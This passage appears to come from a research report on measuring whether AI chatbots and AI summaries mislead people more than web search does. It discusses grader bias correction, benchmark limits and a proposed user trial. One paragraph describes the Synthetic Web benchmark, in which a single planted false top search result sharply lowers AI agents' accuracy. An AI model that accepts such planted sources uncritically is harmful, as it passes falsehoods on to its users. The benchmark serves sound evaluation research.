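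The correction makes the result less biased but less precise. When Agnoli and colleagues applied it, their support rate for health statements rose from 47.1% to 56.7%. The raw figure was based on 12,175 statements and had an interval only two points wide. The corrected interval was 23 points wide, because the estimates of the checker's accuracy came from 100 statements, only 33 of which human coders had judged unsupported. Checking a few hundred more statements by hand would have narrowed the interval a lot, while checking another 10,000 automatically would have hardly changed it.

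*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect graders generally push low rates up and high rates down. Failures are usually uncommon, so measured misinformation rates will tend to be too high. Suppose a tool fails 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. The measured failure rate would be 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the reported failures would be false alarms.

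The correction also fails if the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, because the result is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. It would be more informative to conclude that the grader isn't accurate enough to measure a rate that low.

The grader must also be equally accurate for both tools. Suppose a chatbot and a search engine each fail 10% of the time, and a grader catches 80% of the failures for both. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound chatbot answers but 10% of sound results pages, it will report failure rates of 12.5% for the chatbot and 17% for search. The difference in wrongful flags accounts for the entire 4.5-point gap. Results pages may well be harder to grade, since a linked article can quote a false claim several paragraphs before rejecting it.

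*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI grader reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. The grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, because the grader was little better than chance at judging that model's answers. Applying one correction to both models made the error worse, putting the better model 33 points behind. A different method, which corrected each model separately, ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

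### How accurate an AI grader has to be

Researchers have to report a grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each tool, because a single percentage of agreement with humans can hide missed errors. If a tool fails 5% of the time, a grader that passes every answer will agree with a perfect human grader 95% of the time while catching none of the failures.

How accurate graders need to be depends on the size of the difference being measured. If a grader is equally accurate for both tools, the measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a five-point gap would appear as 3.25 points. When failures are rare, specificity matters most, and any difference in the grader's false-alarm rates for the two tools carries over almost fully into the result. To detect a five-point gap, those rates should match to within about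 a point.

Few AI graders have shown that level of accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested a grader that looks for contradictions in answers about images. The grader caught 78% of the answers that human graders had marked as contradictory, but only 63% of the answers it flagged were actually contradictory. Its verdicts can help rank models that differ widely, but they are weak evidence for comparing models that are close.

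Confirming that a grader is good enough takes a lot of human labelling. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a grader had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Getting an interval narrower than ten points took about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited AI-graded answers. Rare failures require more labelling, because a grader that raised no false alarms on 150 sound answers could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 2%.

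Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. *DeepFact* found that PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of research claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels. When Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on health answers that physicians had already graded, it agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. Matching a single human is therefore sometimes the wrong test for an AI grader. A better test would have several people judge a sample, settle their disagreements with evidence, and compare the grader's verdicts with the ones they reach.

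### What the main benchmarks can say about search

Most published benchmarks compare AI models with one another, so a good score doesn't show that an assistant misleads people less than web search does.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard is useful because it scores several abilities separately, whereas a single average could hide that a model improved at one and got worse at another. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions that required a search tool, compared with 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the newer model did worse at keeping long answers faithful to a supplied document, scoring 69.0% compared with 74.2%. Oumi found the same pattern in AI Overviews after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

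*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of search results. Shah and Ozgur built an invented web of 15,476 articles, asked AI agents 587 questions about it and, in half of the runs, placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the agents could search and read without limit. Only the false article changed, so it must have caused the drop. But 43% of the invented sites had low credibility, far more than would be expected on Google, and the agents couldn't recognise trusted publishers by name. The models tested are also old. Shah and Ozgur also gave people the task, and say the results confirm that the agents had enough information but failed to search and compare it properly.

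Two other benchmarks include human searchers. *MERRIN* (2026) tests agents on questions that require text, images, video or audio from a web full of conflicting evidence. The best agent answered 40.1% correctly, and people did better than the agents with fewer, more precise searches. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes complete records of human searches for all 373 of its questions. The best AI system got 19.3% of the questions exactly right. But the human searches are the standard to meet, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often human searchers go wrong. Both sets of questions are much harder than most everyday lookups.

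Benchmarks for deep research agents mostly check citations. Rao and colleagues summarise two of them. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% to 94% of cases. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that links from 14 models usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every company's models and fell as agents searched more. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

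| Benchmark | What it can show | What it can't show about search |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (Haas and colleagues) | How many obscure facts a model remembers | Anything, because the models don't search |
| FACTS search test (Cheng and colleagues) | How well a model answers with a search tool | What a person would learn from the same results |
| Same-day news (Stanford HAI) | Whether chatbots keep up with the news | Whether readers of links keep up better |
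| Synthetic Web (Shah and Ozgur) | How much one false top result misleads an agent | How often real search engines rank a falsehood first |
| *MERRIN* | Whether people or agents find hard answers better | How either does on everyday questions or rumours |
| DeepResearch Bench and DRACO | How good a long report and its citations are | Whether someone using links would make fewer errors |

### A test of outputs joined to a trial with users

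A trial with users can cover only a few questions, so it works best alongside a larger test of outputs. Researchers can use the two together to estimate every variable in the formula B = e·a + (1 − e)·r.

1. **Collect questions.** Draw a random sample of real queries and a separate set of false claims that began to circulate in a fixed period, including some that no fact-checker has covered. Write a neutral and a leading version of each claim. If the gaps between tools have a correlation of 0.5 across the two versions, telling 10% from 15% takes about 255 claims.
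2. **Run the tools.** On one day, put every question to a page of plain links, the same page with its AI summary and a chatbot with web access. Save everything, including the linked pages.
3. **Check the method.** Run one tool twice as if it were two different tools, which should show no real difference. Add some answers with known errors to see whether the graders catch them.
4. **Grade blind.** Estimate each grader's accuracy separately for each tool, then calculate the exposure rate *e* for each kind of question.
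5. **Run the trial.** Randomly assign people to one of the three tools or to no research at all. Let them write their own queries, record what they see and open, and test what they believe afterwards.
6. **Combine the results.** Grade what participants saw by the same rules. The trial then gives *a*, the share of exposed people who accept a falsehood, and *r*, the share of the others who still end up wrong. Use these with the exposure rates from the larger test to estimate false beliefs for several mixes of questions.

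The trial is the most expensive part because it needs many participants. If the real false-belief rates were 12.5% for a chatbot and 14.5% for search, as in the first invented example of the formula, detecting the difference would take about 4,600 people per tool answering one question each. That is roughly eight times as many people as in AISI's comparison. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number needed, though not proportionally, because one person's answers are not independent of each other, just as two wordings of one claim are not.

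### What every report should state

- Where the questions came from, what share concerned false claims, and the results for each kind of question and wording
- The main outcome, the rule for scoring a page of links, and the result under at least one other rule
- How many answers were debunks, muddled, refusals or false, as shares of all questions
- The date of the test, the date on which the researchers fixed the truth, and where readers can find the saved results
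- The product, version, account type, location and language, and whether an AI summary appeared
- The number of separate claims, as well as the number of answers and of runs per question
- The difference between the tools with its interval, calculated by claim, and the size of difference that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible
- Who or what graded the answers, how accurate the grading was for each tool, and the rates before and after correction
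- Who paid for the work, and whether they sell AI tools, search or fact-checking

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: S4, the Michigan Public copy of NPR's article, is again not used. Earlier researcher's notes said the tool barred NPR's pages, copies included, and asked you to confirm that the copy may be used; no confirmation has come. The NPR figures and scoring rule here are those already in the report. -->
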